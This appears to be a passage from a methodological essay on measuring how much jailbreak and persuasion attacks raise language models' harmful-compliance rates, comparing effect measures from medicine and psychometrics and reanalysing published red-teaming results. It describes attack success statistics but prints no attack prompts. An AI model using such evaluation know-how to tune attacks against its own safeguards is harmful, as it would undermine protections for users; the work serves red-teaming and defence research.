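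Huitfeldt and colleagues describe their case for the survival ratio as purely theoretical. They cite evidence that the relative risk is stable for treatments that reduce risk, but call for tests of the survival ratio where an exposure increases risk, the case that corresponds to an attack. They do show that the choice of measure can greatly change a prediction. An Israeli study found that a Covid-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, by 3.2. For a patient whose risk is already 1%, the predicted risk after vaccination is 3.2% if the relative risk is constant, but 1.0027% if the survival ratio is constant.

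### The defence of the odds ratio

In 2020 Doi and colleagues proposed that medical researchers replace the relative risk with the odds ratio. Their argument starts from the fact that the relative risk's upper limit falls as the baseline risk rises. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on combining medical trials, restates the point that trials with very different baseline risks can share an odds ratio but can't all share a relative risk.

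This is correct, but it shows only that a constant odds ratio is possible. Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*, call the reasoning circular because Doi and colleagues assumed a constant odds ratio and then found that the odds ratio was portable. The upper limit also doesn't count against the refusal ratio, which can be constant at any control rate if the attack raises success.

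Doi and colleagues also pooled 140,620 trials from 14,960 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of several trials on one question) and found no correlation between the odds ratio and the baseline risk. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Is OR "portable" in meta-analysis?*, objected that mixing trials of unrelated treatments could mask correlations within each meta-analysis. They calculated the correlation separately within 40,243 meta-analyses from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. In nearly half of them, it was above 0.5 or below −0.5. Most correlations were negative, meaning that odds ratios tended to be higher in trials with lower baseline risks.

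That result is weaker than it looks. Some of these meta-analyses had only three trials, and with three trials and no ties, a rank correlation is stronger than 0.5 a third of the time by chance. Chance also pushes the correlation downwards, because a control group that happens to have few cases produces both a low baseline and a high odds ratio, even if the true odds ratio is the same in every trial.

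Doi and colleagues stood by their position in *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022). They accept that people misread odds ratios but consider this trivial compared with the relative risk's lack of portability. They propose doing the analysis with odds ratios and converting the result into risks at the end. Xiao and colleagues argue that this conversion is biased.

In a 2021 reply, Xiao and colleagues compared the relative risk and the odds ratio across 20,198 meta-analyses. Portability varied across settings, and in some meta-analyses the relative risk was portable and the odds ratio was not. They concluded that neither measure is universally portable and that researchers should report how the effect changes with the baseline. This seems the best reading of the medical evidence.

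Huitfeldt and colleagues add a mathematical objection. If two groups have the same mix of switches, so does the group formed by merging them, and a measure that depended only on switches would have the same value in all three. But the odds ratio is non-collapsible, meaning that merging two groups with the same odds ratio produces a different one, unless the attack has no effect or the two groups have identical rates. So the same mix of switches can't explain a constant odds ratio across groups, although they caution against drawing very general conclusions from this.

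If resistance varies along a logistic curve and an attack lowers it by a fixed amount, the odds ratio is the same at every control rate. Colnet and colleagues prove a more general result: for each standard measure, there is a model of how outcomes arise under which that measure captures the effect exactly. Much of the disagreement over measures is therefore about how attacks work. An attack that makes a model slightly more willing to comply with everything plausibly fits the logistic model, while one that either defeats the safeguards or has no effect is more like a switch.

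### Carrying an effect over to a different mix of requests

Colnet and colleagues also conclude that the risk difference (epidemiologists' name for the point difference) is the easiest measure to generalise from the people in a trial to a population with different characteristics. It is the only standard measure that can separate the effect from the baseline both within subgroups and for the population as a whole.

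Risk differences have the advantage that they can be averaged across categories of request, weighted by each category's share of requests. Suppose an attack adds 30 percentage points to the success rate on one category and 5 points on another. In a test with equal numbers of each, the overall gain is 17.5 points. If only 10% of real requests belong to the first category and the rest to the second, the expected gain in use is 7.5 points. This calculation doesn't require control rates. Averaging relative risks or refusal ratios does, because the weights depend on the control rate in each category. No such weighting works for odds ratios in general.

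In a simulation by Colnet and colleagues, six characteristics affected a continuous outcome, such as a pain score, and four of them differed between the trial and the target population. Only two of those four influenced the size of the treatment effect. Adjusting for those two was enough to generalise the risk difference, but the other measures required adjusting for all four.

The result is more limited for yes-or-no outcomes. A 30-point gain is impossible if the control rate is above 70%, so the point difference can be independent of the baseline only within a certain range. In the Russian roulette example, it always depends on the baseline, because the game can't kill people who would have died anyway. Colnet and colleagues note that generalising the difference then requires accounting for every characteristic that affects the baseline and differs between the populations, so the measure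 loses its advantage.

AI evaluators can often avoid the problem because they can test the model they care about with and without an attack, using their own mix of requests. A doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. As Huitfeldt and colleagues point out, anyone who knows both risks doesn't need to carry over an effect measure. Portability matters more when ranking attacks that different teams tested on different models.

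### Counting successes or refusals

Another weakness of the relative risk is that the choice of outcome can reverse a comparison. *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions* (Shannin and Brumback, 2022) compares death rates among people with Covid-19 in Italy and Mexico in June 2020. It deliberately ignores confounding factors such as the amount of testing, so its figures illustrate the arithmetic and do not estimate how well each health system performed.

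| Age | Italy | Mexico | Points | Relative risk of death | Survival ratio | Odds ratio for death | Odds ratio for survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | 0.9% | 7.5% | 6.6 | 8.33 | 0.93 | 8.93 | 0.11 |
| 60–69 | 10.6% | 25.3% | 14.7 | 2.39 | 0.84 | 2.86 | 0.35 |

Being treated in Mexico harmed the younger group more if the harm is measured by the relative risk of death, but the older group more if it is measured by the relative risk of survival. Health officials could therefore use the same data to justify giving priority to either group. The odds ratio puts the younger group first whether they count deaths or survivals, because switching outcomes only inverts it. The point difference also ranks the groups the same way for both outcomes, but it puts the older group first.

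Shannin and Brumback prove that the odds ratio and the risk difference agree whenever the relative risks for both outcomes do, as was the case for the persuasion principles. For four rates drawn at random between 0% and 100%, all the measures agree five times in six. But half of those cases compare a rise with a fall, where the measures can't disagree. When both effects go in the same direction, the measures disagree a third of the time, about as often as they did for the seven persuasion principles.

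One way to remove the ambiguity is to choose whether to count successes or refusals based on the direction of the effect, as Sheps proposed. Van der Laan and colleagues defined such a measure in 2007 and called it the switch relative risk. It uses the refusal ratio when an attack raises the success rate and the ordinary relative risk when an attack lowers it. With this measure, the drop from 99.9% to 99.6% in the 2025 persuasion study is expressed as a 0.3% decrease in successes rather than a 300% increase in refusals.

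The same rule suggests counting successes when testing a defence. If a defence reduces an attack's success rate from 50% to 10%, it prevents 80% of the attacks that would have succeeded.

### Variation between medical studies

If a measure is portable, its value should vary little from one study of a treatment to another. Many researchers believe that the risk difference varies more than the ratio measures. Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes of the risk difference, relative risk*, tested this on 64,929 meta-analyses from Cochrane reviews published between 2003 and 2020. For each meta-analysis, they calculated *I*² with the risk difference, the relative risk and the odds ratio. *I*² is the percentage of the variation between studies that reflects real differences rather than sampling error.

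With the most widely used estimation method, *I*² was zero in 48% of the meta-analyses for risk differences and in about 56% for either ratio. *I*² was more than one percentage point higher for the risk difference than for a ratio in about 40% of the meta-analyses, and more than one point lower in 10% to 15%. In about 10% of the meta-analyses, a significance test detected variation in the risk difference but not in a ratio measure, and the reverse happened in about 1%. The overall pattern held when Zhao and colleagues kept only the largest meta-analysis from each review, 3,125 in total.

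Shrier, Poole and VanderWeele had already challenged this kind of evidence in *Is the risk difference really a more heterogeneous measure?*. A test may detect variation more often on one scale simply because it has more statistical power there, meaning a better chance of detecting variation that exists. University of North Carolina lecture slides, *Non uniform treatment effects* (2019), summarise their argument: one can construct cases where the test has more power for the risk difference and others where it has more power for the odds ratio, and it is unclear how to compare the amount of variation across scales with different units. Schmidt, Dudbridge and Groenwold (2018) agree about power but say theory also gives grounds to expect the odds ratio to vary less.

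Zhao and colleagues used *I*² partly to avoid relying on tests alone, but the objection still partly applies. *I*² compares real variation with sampling error, so it tends to be lower on scales with noisier estimates, and ratios are very noisy when events are rare. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that *I*² rises with sample size and offer their results only as supporting evidence. The results make it somewhat more likely that ratios are the more stable measures in medicine. They don't show which ratio is best, since the relative risk and the odds ratio gave similar results, and they don't cover attacks on AI models.

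### Current medical guidance and a choice of measures

The *Cochrane Handbook* is a standard manual for reviews of medical evidence. Its chapter *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2023) lists the risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference and number needed to treat for yes-or-no outcomes. The 2021 edition, as quoted by Huitfeldt and colleagues, advises predicting a patient's risk under treatment by combining an assumed baseline risk with the relative effect. Cochrane training slides suggest weighing how easily readers understand a measure, how consistent it is across studies, and its mathematical properties. They warn that the risk difference can vary more with baseline risk and that the relative risk can depend heavily on which outcome counts as the event.

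Crocker, Todd and Clegg (2025), in *Around the EQUATOR With Clin‐STAR*, give more specific advice for research on older people, where baseline risks differ widely. They recommend calculating the odds ratio because they consider it portable. They then convert it into a risk ratio and a risk difference for a range of plausible baselines, so that readers don't mistake the odds ratio for a risk ratio. Their approach suits jailbreak studies that need a common scale, although the case for portability is weaker than they suggest.

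The table below matches each question to a measure. In the rows about strength, the choice of measure depends on how the attack works, which evaluators often don't know. When they don't, they can calculate more than one measure and check whether the ranking changes.

| Question | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How many more harmful answers will users get? | Percentage-point difference | Applies only to the control rates and mix of requests in the test, unless the evaluator adjusts for them |
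| How many times more often does the attack succeed? | Relative risk | Has a low upper limit when the control rate is high, and doesn't show how common success is |
| How strong is an attack that either overturns a refusal or has no effect? | Refusal ratio | Varies with the mix of requests if the attack works best on those that the model nearly answers anyway |
| How strong is an attack that lowers the model's resistance by a fixed amount? | Odds ratio or log-odds shift | Readers mistake it for a relative risk, and the evidence that it stays constant is mixed |
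| How strong is an attack that gets requests past a separate filter? | Relative risk | Stops being constant if the attack also changes how the model responds, or if the filter blocks some kinds of request more than others |
| What share of successful attacks does a defence prevent? | One minus the relative risk of success with the defence | Doesn't show how many attacks still succeed |

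## Telling a real difference from a ceiling or floor effect

An attack that gains 20 percentage points on one model and 4 on another may have had the same effect on both if the success rate on the second was close to the floor (0%) or the ceiling (100%). Psychometrics, the branch of psychology concerned with testing, has long dealt with this problem because exams also turn a continuous quantity, how much a student knows, into passes and fails.

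### Success as crossing a threshold

Psychometricians treat a pass as a sign that a hidden quantity has crossed a threshold. In a jailbreak test, that quantity is the model's tendency to comply, which varies between conversations. The judge records a success whenever the tendency exceeds the threshold, but not by how much.

Suppose this tendency follows a normal distribution, and an attack shifts the whole distribution up by half a standard deviation. The next table shows the results for four thresholds, with each measure calculated from unrounded rates.

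| Threshold, relative to the control average | Control | Attack | Points | Relative risk | Refusals overturned | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 standard deviations below | 93.3% | 97.7% | 4.4 | 1.05 | 66% | 1.12 |
| 0.25 above (midway between the groups) | 40.1% | 59.9% | 19.7 | 1.49 | 33% | 0.80 |
| 1 above | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 | 1.94 | 18% | 0.86 |
| 2 above | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 | 2.94 | 4.5% | 1.12 |

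The attack is equally strong in every row, but its gain in percentage points is more than four times as large in the second row as in the first or last. The attack raises the tendency in every conversation by half a standard deviation, so it creates a success only where the tendency was less than that far below the threshold. About 20% of control conversations are in that range when the threshold is near the control average, but only 4.4% are when the threshold is two standard deviations above it.

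The probit difference is 0.5 in every row because it assumes exactly this model. The log-odds shift varies a little because a logistic curve has fatter tails than a normal curve. Both measures correct for the position of the threshold if the assumed curve is about right and the attack doesn't change its spread.

An attack might well change the spread, for instance by making a model more erratic. If an attack raises the average by half a standard deviation and doubles the spread, the success rate rises from 2.3% to 22.7% with the threshold in the last row. With the threshold in the first row, the same attack lowers the success rate from 93.3% to 84.1%. You can't tell from a single pair of rates whether the curve moved, widened or did both.

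Data from two thresholds can separate a change in the average from a change in the spread. *Using Heteroskedastic Ordered Probit Models to Recover Moments of Continuous Test Score* (2016) describes a way to estimate both from exam results that states publish only as categories, such as "Basic", "Proficient" and "Advanced". A judge that grades responses as no, partial or full compliance supplies the same kind of data. In the invented example of graded responses, at least partial compliance stayed at 50% and full compliance rose from 20% to 40%. If the tendency to comply is normally distributed in both conditions, its average didn't change and its spread became 3.3 times as wide.

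Researchers can rarely observe the hidden quantity, but they sometimes can in medicine. Druetz, van den Hoogen and colleagues (2022) studied 754 Haitian schoolchildren before and after a campaign that handed out malaria drugs (*Etramp5 as a useful serological marker in children to assess the immediate*). They measured the children's antibodies to five malaria proteins. Antibody levels for all five fell by a statistically significant amount compared with the trend in children who had not taken the drugs.

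Druetz and colleagues also classified each child as positive or negative for each protein, depending on whether the antibody level exceeded a cut-off, and three of the five effects disappeared. Which of the other two remained significant depended on the scale:

| Protein | Share of children positive | Points | Odds ratio | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP1-19 | 29–40% | significant | significant | not significant |
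| Etramp5 | under 10% | not significant | significant | significant |

The protein with mid-range rates showed an effect in percentage points, and the one near the floor showed an effect in relative risk, as expected under the threshold model. The children were not randomly assigned to treatment, but that weakness applies equally to every column.

### Trends in "percent proficient"

The No Child Left Behind Act made the position of a threshold a political matter in the United States. The law required each state to choose a passing score and report the percentage of students above it, and schools with too few "proficient" students risked sanctions. Officials also tracked the gap in percent proficient between student groups.

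Holland (2002), in *Two Measures of Change in the Gaps Between the CDFs of Test-Score*, compared two ways to measure the gap between two groups' test scores. On a plot of the share of students below each score in each group, the vertical distance between the curves at the passing score is the gap in percent proficient, and the horizontal distance is the gap in points between students at the same percentile of their groups. Holland showed that when the curves shift slightly to the left or right, as they often do in real data, the two measures can easily lead to contradictory conclusions about whether the gap is growing.

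The table of thresholds above illustrates this. Suppose two groups of students are half a standard deviation apart and the passing score is two standard deviations above the lower group's average. The gap between their pass rates is 4.4 percentage points. If both groups improve by 1.75 standard deviations, the gap widens to 19.7 points, and if both improve by the same amount again, it narrows to 4.4. The horizontal gap is half a standard deviation throughout. Real improvements are much smaller, but they distort the trend in the pass-rate gap in the same way.

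In *The problem with “proficiency”*, Ho (2008) extended the criticism from the statistics to the policies that relied on them. The American Institutes for Research (AIR, 2021) repeated the warning in a later brief, saying that percent proficient can mislead about both trends and gaps, and more so when scores aren't normally distributed, which AIR thinks is most of the time. Non-normal scores are also a problem for the probit difference, which removes the effect of the passing score only if both groups' scores are normal and equally spread out.

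Attack researchers can make the same mistake when they follow a series of models over time. If newer models refuse more and control rates drop from 40% to 2%, an attack that always shifts the tendency by half a standard deviation will gain 20 percentage points on the oldest model and 4 on the newest. A chart of the gains would suggest that developers had nearly fixed the vulnerability, even though the attack was equally strong on every model.

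### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

If an attack works better on model A than on model B, its effect depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, showed that many claimed interactions hold only on a particular scale.

Loftus's example is a memory experiment in which people try to recall something after either 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. Recall drops further in the second condition, but that doesn't show that people forget faster there. Loftus argued that recall rates are interesting only for what they reveal about something hidden, such as the quality of the stored information. He drew four curves that could link that quality to the recall rate, all of which fitted the same four recall rates. Under two of the curves, forgetting was faster in the second condition. Under one it was equally fast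 in both, and under another it was slower in the second.

In a crossover, model A complies less often than model B without the attack but more often with it. Any scale that keeps the rates in order will show that A moved further, because A started lower and finished higher. According to Loftus, crossovers are the only interactions that researchers can trust if all they know is that the rate rises with the hidden quantity. To trust other interactions, they need to know the exact form of the curve relating the two, and an analyst who calculates a log-odds shift is in effect assuming one such form. Knowing only that the curve is S-shaped isn't enough, because it bends upwards in one part and downwards in another.

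Loftus's rule explains when the measures of uplift must agree. Each measure ranks attacks by the difference between two rates on its own scale. The point difference uses the rates themselves, the relative risk uses their logarithms, and the share of refusals overturned uses the logarithms of the failure rates. All three scales keep the rates in the same order, so none can reverse a crossover. In the 2026 persuasion study, for example, commitment rose from 47% to 83% while social proof rose from 57% to 76%, so commitment has the larger effect on every such scale. Only four of the 21 pairs of principles are crossovers. In each of the other 17, either principle can rank first, depending on the scale.

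Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, use an everyday example to explain why the scale matters. On a 100 km trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The same increase in speed saves different amounts of time, even though both scales are valid and there is no ceiling or floor. Wagenmakers and colleagues regard ceiling and floor effects as only one symptom of the more general problem that measured quantities seldom rise in proportion to hidden ones.

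They also add a category between crossovers and removable interactions, for cases where two of the rates are equal. Suppose two models comply with 20% and 60% of plain requests and an attack brings both to 100%. If those rates are exact, the attack had a larger effect on the first model on any scale, because that model started lower and ended at the same rate. But tests have very little power to detect small differences near a ceiling, so the true rates under attack may differ. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn against using results from a condition that is too easy or too hard as evidence of an interaction that no scale can remove.

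A floor or ceiling effect can also hide a real interaction, leading researchers to conclude wrongly that none exists. *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning* reports a memory experiment in which nine of the 20 people who had practised least scored zero after a week. The paper acknowledges that this floor might have hidden faster forgetting in that group.

*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) gives an easily applied form of the rule. An experiment with two models, each tested with and without an attack, has three effects: the average effect of the attack, the average difference between the models, and the interaction. The smallest of the three is always uninterpretable. In Jordan's results for Opus 5 (29.3% to 65.8%) and Opus 4.5 (6.5% to 32.3%), the attack added 31 points on average and the models differed by 28 points on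 average. The interaction, measured as half the difference between the two gains, is the smallest effect at 5 points, and switching to the odds ratio reverses its direction.

Psychologists have been slow to absorb this. When Wagenmakers and colleagues showed 100 students and academics a graph of a removable interaction, only four recognised it as one. None of the 14 introductory statistics textbooks they checked mentioned the issue. In a year of articles in *Psychology and Aging*, they found 66 significant interactions, of which four were clear crossovers. Attack success is a yes-or-no outcome, and Rohrer and Arslan's *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* lists such outcomes among the situations where interactions can appear or disappear depending on the scale.

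### What the Rasch model adds

The threshold model describes one set of conversations at a time. The Rasch model, which Georg Rasch developed for exams, puts people and questions on a single scale, so that the log-odds of a correct answer equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. For attacks, the AI model's tendency to comply in a given condition replaces ability, and each request has its own difficulty.

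Under the Rasch model, an attack adds the same amount to the log-odds of success for every request. If it adds 1, a request with a control rate of 2% rises to 5.3%, one at 50% rises to 73%, and one at 90% rises to 96%. If the first request instead rose to 30% and the second only to 55%, no single shift would fit both, and the attack's strength would depend on the request. Researchers can therefore test whether the log-odds scale is a good choice, as long as they keep the results for individual requests.

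With at least three attacks and three sets of requests, a test is possible without assuming any particular curve. One of Loftus's numerical examples, read here as the success rates of three attacks, shows how:

| | Requests 1 | Requests 2 | Requests 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack R | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Attack Q | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Attack P | 10% | 35% | 55% |

The table has no crossovers. R beats Q and Q beats P on every set of requests, and every attack does best on the third set. Suppose that, on some scale that preserves the order of the rates, each rate is the sum of the attack's strength (R, Q or P) and the ease of the request set (E1, E2 or E3). R does better on set 2 (70%) than Q does on set 3 (65%), so R + E2 > Q + E3. Q does better on set 1 (45%) than P does on set 2 (35%), so Q + E1 > P + E2. Adding these inequalities and cancelling Q and E2 gives R + E1 > P + E3, so R should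 do better on set 1 than P does on set 3. But R succeeds on 50% of set 1 and P succeeds on 55% of set 3, so no such scale exists.

So no scale can give each of these attacks a single strength that applies to all three sets of requests. The rates violate a condition called double cancellation. Sampling error could easily produce a violation this small, so a researcher would need many conversations to estimate each of the nine rates.

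### What Tobit models assume

Tobit models handle scores that pile up at a limit. They assume that hidden scores follow a normal distribution with constant spread, and that each recorded score equals the hidden one unless the hidden one is past the limit, in which case the limit is recorded. They estimate how far the distribution extends past the limit from the share of scores at the limit and the values of the rest.

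Suppose a judge rates the harmfulness of responses on a scale that stops at 10. Without that limit, the scores for two attacks would be normally distributed with averages of 9 and 11, both with a standard deviation of 2. With the limit, about 31% of the first attack's responses and 69% of the second's receive the maximum, so the recorded averages are 8.6 and 9.6, and the recorded difference is half the real one. A Tobit model would recover the full two points if its assumptions held, including the normal distribution. But no recorded score is above 10, so the data can't show whether the scores would follow that distribution there.

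The model also requires a score that varies below the limit, so it can't be applied to single yes-or-no labels. It doesn't obviously suit an attack success rate either, because there are no rates above 100% for the limit to hide.

Researchers can sometimes avoid a ceiling or floor effect by using a finer scale. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on attitudes to policy, measured opinions with sliders from 0 to 100 in its second study, partly to reduce ceiling effects. A finer scale helps only if it distinguishes cases that would otherwise share the top score, so a slider helps little if most answers are still at 100.

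### Twelve models on several scales

The attack data in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) can be used to compare effect-size scales. Pal sent 400 harmful requests to each of twelve models, first plain and then inside published jailbreak prompts. Success rates ranged from 1.8% to 16.8% for the plain requests (the control) and from 9.4% to 70.8% for the jailbreak versions.

The gain ranged from 7.6 points for Gemini-2.5-Pro to 59.0 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. In log-odds, the same two models had the smallest and largest shifts, but these were only 1.7 and 2.9. Pal concludes that log-odds are the best scale for comparing uplift across models, because the gain in points mostly reflects the starting rate. In this sample, the gain in points has a correlation of 0.996 with the attack rate, so it adds almost no information beyond that rate.

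The criticism of point gains is sound, but the narrow range doesn't show that log-odds are the right scale. Other measures calculated from Pal's rates give the following ranges:

| Measure | Lowest | Highest | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference | 7.6 | 59.0 | 7.8 |
| Share of refusals overturned | 8% | 67% | 8.6 |
| Probit difference | 0.78 | 1.73 | 2.2 |
| Log-odds shift | 1.73 | 2.90 | 1.7 |
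| Logarithm of the relative risk | 1.36 | 1.95 | 1.4 |

Across the twelve models, the relative risk varies less than the odds ratio. It runs from 3.9 to 7.0, a range of 0.59 on the natural-log scale, compared with 1.17 for the odds ratio. If uniformity were the criterion, Pal's data would favour the relative risk. A standard test for variation beyond chance, treating the samples as independent as Pal does, gives *p* ≈ 0.2 for the relative risk and *p* ≈ 0.07 for the odds ratio. The data are therefore consistent with a single relative risk for all twelve models, and marginally consistent with a single odds ratio.

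Whether the attack affected small or large models more depends on the scale, which makes this an example of a removable interaction in published jailbreak data. The attack raised the success rate by an average of 44 percentage points for the six models that Pal classes as small and 15 for the six large ones. The average increase in log-odds was only slightly larger for the small models (2.33 against 2.00), and Pal treats this difference as weak evidence, partly because a few mistakes by the judge could account for it. The average relative risk was higher for the large models (6.3 against 5.0).

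A uniform effect across models is weak evidence for the scale that shows it, because the scale may have been chosen to produce that result. If a set of models has no crossovers and no ties, some scale exists on which the attack moved every model by exactly the same amount. Pal's twelve models form 66 pairs, with three crossovers and three ties. The clearest crossover is between Qwen2.5-0.5B, which rose from 11.8% to 70.8%, and Gemma-2-2B, which rose from 16.8% to 65.2%. Even in this pair, the difference between the attack rates could be due to chance. The ties are between three models with control rates of 1.8%, or about seven successes each, and their true rates could be anywhere from about 0.9% to 3.6%.

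Pal's data give a better argument against the relative risk, which is that it has an upper limit. Even if the attack had always succeeded on Gemma-2-2B, the relative risk would have been 6.0, below the sample's highest of 7.0. No model with a control rate above 26% could reach even the lowest, 3.9. The uniform relative risks in this sample therefore can't extend to models that comply more readily. A uniform odds ratio could, but we don't know whether it does, because none of Pal's control rates is above 17%.

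### The judge's definition of success

Using a judge also requires a threshold for how much compliance counts as success. The Qwen3 judge that Nguyen and colleagues used follows a published rubric that gives a refusal a score of zero and rates any other response from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. The rubric converts the two ratings to an average between 0 and 1, and Nguyen and colleagues set an explicit threshold, counting anything above 0.5 as a success. A response rated 3 for both qualities scores exactly 0.5 and fails, but one more point on either rating would make it a success.

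Searching for refusal phrases is a much less strict test, because any response without one of the listed phrases counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues also used a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The next table shows the success rates of their eight attacks on Vicuna-7B, labelled A to H, under each of the three judges.

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
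|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 80% | 6% |
| B | 100% | 4% | 64% |
| C | 98% | 34% | 64% |
| D | 96% | 44% | 34% |
| E | 92% | 18% | 100% |
| F | 90% | 36% | 34% |
| G | 78% | 0% | 32% |
| H | 40% | 4% | 44% |
| None (control) | 30% | 4% | 24% |

With the phrase search, six of the eight attacks score between 90% and 100% and look almost equally effective. With the Qwen3 judge, the same six range from 6% to 100%. Attacks B and F, for example, are 10 points apart with the phrase search and 30 with the Qwen3 judge. A threshold model predicts this pattern when a lenient threshold puts nearly every attack at the ceiling and a stricter one falls in the middle of the range.

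But the two judges differ in more than strictness. If the Qwen3 judge were just a stricter version of the phrase search, every response it counted as a success would also pass the phrase search, and no attack could score higher with Qwen3. Attacks E and H do score higher with it. Of the 50 requests, at least four for E and at least two for H succeeded according to the Qwen3 judge but not the phrase search. A likely reason is that some responses apologise or object and then answer anyway.

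Attack A shows the opposite error. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 responses selected for the classifier and found that 31 only restated the request, with no refusal phrase and nothing useful to an attacker. The classifier's ratings differ again, at 80% for A and 0% for G. Converting between scales cannot turn one of these columns into another, because the judges responded to different features of the answers. Nguyen and colleagues note that only independent labels for individual responses could show which judge made the mistakes.

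### Attacks that all reach 100%

The phrase search counted attacks A and B as successful on all 50 requests. They also have the same control rate, so any measure of uplift will be equal for both. But under the Qwen3 judge, their success rates were 6% and 64%.

Loftus's argument has the same limit. He assumed that no rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because the curve that links the hidden quantity to the rate has to keep rising. Where the curve is flat, many values of the hidden quantity produce the same rate, so you can't work out the value from the rate.

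Log-odds don't solve the ceiling problem, because they are undefined at 100%. Some analysts add half a success and half a failure to the counts to get a finite answer. Fifty successes in 50 attempts then give odds of 101, while 200 in 200 give odds of 401. The second attack looks about four times as strong only because it was tried four times as often.

If an attack succeeds 50 times out of 50, we can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate is above about 94%, which in log-odds means anything from about 2.8 upwards. Two attacks with that result could be equally strong or differ greatly in strength. To tell them apart, a researcher has to collect new data with harder requests or fewer tries, or have a stricter judge rescore the saved responses.

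## Estimating a control rate close to zero

When a model almost never complies without an attack, one or two control responses can greatly change how strong the attack looks. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, for example, Qwen3-8B complied with none of 50 requests without the attack and 25 of 50 with it. Adding half a success and half a failure to each condition gives attack odds of 25.5/25.5, or 1, and control odds of 0.5/50.5, so the odds ratio is 101. It would have been 33 with one control success and 19 with two.

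Suppose the true success rate is 2% without the attack and 50% with it, so the true odds ratio is 49. The next table shows what a researcher would find with 50 control responses if the attack succeeded in exactly 25 of 50 attempts. The relative risks and odds ratios include the added halves.

| Control successes | Chance | Points | Refusals overturned | Relative risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
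| 0 | 36% | 50 | 50% | 51 | 101 |
| 1 | 37% | 48 | 49% | 17 | 33 |
| 2 | 19% | 46 | 48% | 10 | 19 |
| 3 | 6% | 44 | 47% | 7 | 14 |
| True values | | 48 | 49% | 25 | 49 |

The point difference and the share of refusals overturned hardly change from row to row, but the odds ratio falls by a factor of seven. No control count gives an odds ratio close to 49.

The smallest count in the table causes most of this instability. The squared standard error of a log-odds shift is roughly the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts, so a cell with 25 responses adds 0.04 and a cell with one response adds 1. In Pal's data, the standard error is 0.17 for a model with a control rate of 16.0% and 0.41 for one with a control rate of 1.8%, although both received 400 requests in each condition. About 86% of the second model's squared standard error comes from its roughly seven control successes.

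Even a large sample gives an imprecise odds ratio if it contains very few successes. In the 2025 persuasion study, social proof raised the success rate from 1.0% to 17.5%, an odds ratio of 21 with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 40. The interval is wide because the control condition produced only ten successes, although each condition had 1,000 conversations. Reducing the control's contribution to the standard error of the log odds ratio to 0.3 takes about 11 successes, which requires about 550 responses at a control rate of 2% and 11,000 at 0.1%.

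### The upper limit after no successes

If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper 95% limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 5.8% for 50 tries. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, gives a shortcut, the rule of three, for samples larger than 30. The limit is about 3/*n*, or 6% after 0 out of 50. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that also works at other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the limit after 0 out of 50 is 8.8%.

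A control rate between 0% and 5.8% is therefore compatible with the Qwen3-8B result. If the attack rate is 50%, the uplift falls in a fairly narrow range, between 44 and 50 percentage points, but the odds ratio could be anything from 16 upwards.

The guide for medical reviewers also warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that a drug is safe. It tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied. For a jailbreak test, the corresponding question is whether the judge would have recognised a success.

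### Adding half a success to every cell

Adding one half to each cell is called the Haldane–Anscombe correction. *Improved estimation in cumulative link models* (2012) traces it to papers by Haldane in 1955 and Anscombe in 1956, which used it to reduce bias in estimated log-odds and keep the estimates finite. According to *Simulation study of estimating between-study variance and overall effect in meta-analysis* (2019), one half is the most common choice because it removes the largest part of the bias in large samples.

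The sample in the example is small, with an expected control count of one, but adding 0.5 still works reasonably well on average. The true log-odds shift is 3.89, and the corrected shift averages 3.73 over all possible control samples. Adding 0.1 instead would give an average of 4.46, and adding 1 would give 3.34. However, a researcher who runs only one test can still get an estimate far from the truth, such as the odds ratio of 101, which is about twice the true value.

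Some analysts add the halves to every table, and others only to tables that contain a zero. *MorphoHELM* (2026), a benchmark for software that analyses microscope images of cells, uses the selective version. Its reason is that correcting every table would move the expected odds ratio away from 1 even when there was no effect, because half a count is a lot in a small table. In the example above, the selective version gives an average shift of 3.93, which is slightly closer to the truth. But after one control success, the odds ratio is 33 if the halves are always added and 49 under the selective version. A paper that reports a corrected odds ratio should therefore say which version it used.

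The correction can also produce a spurious effect when the groups differ in size. Suppose an attack fails on all 50 tries and the control fails on all 500. Adding 0.5 to each cell gives attack odds of 0.5/50.5 and control odds of 0.5/500.5, so the odds ratio is 9.9. *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies* describes an alternative that makes the constant added to each group's cells proportional to that group's share of the total sample. Here the constants would be 0.09 for the attack and 0.91 for the control, and the odds ratio would be 1.

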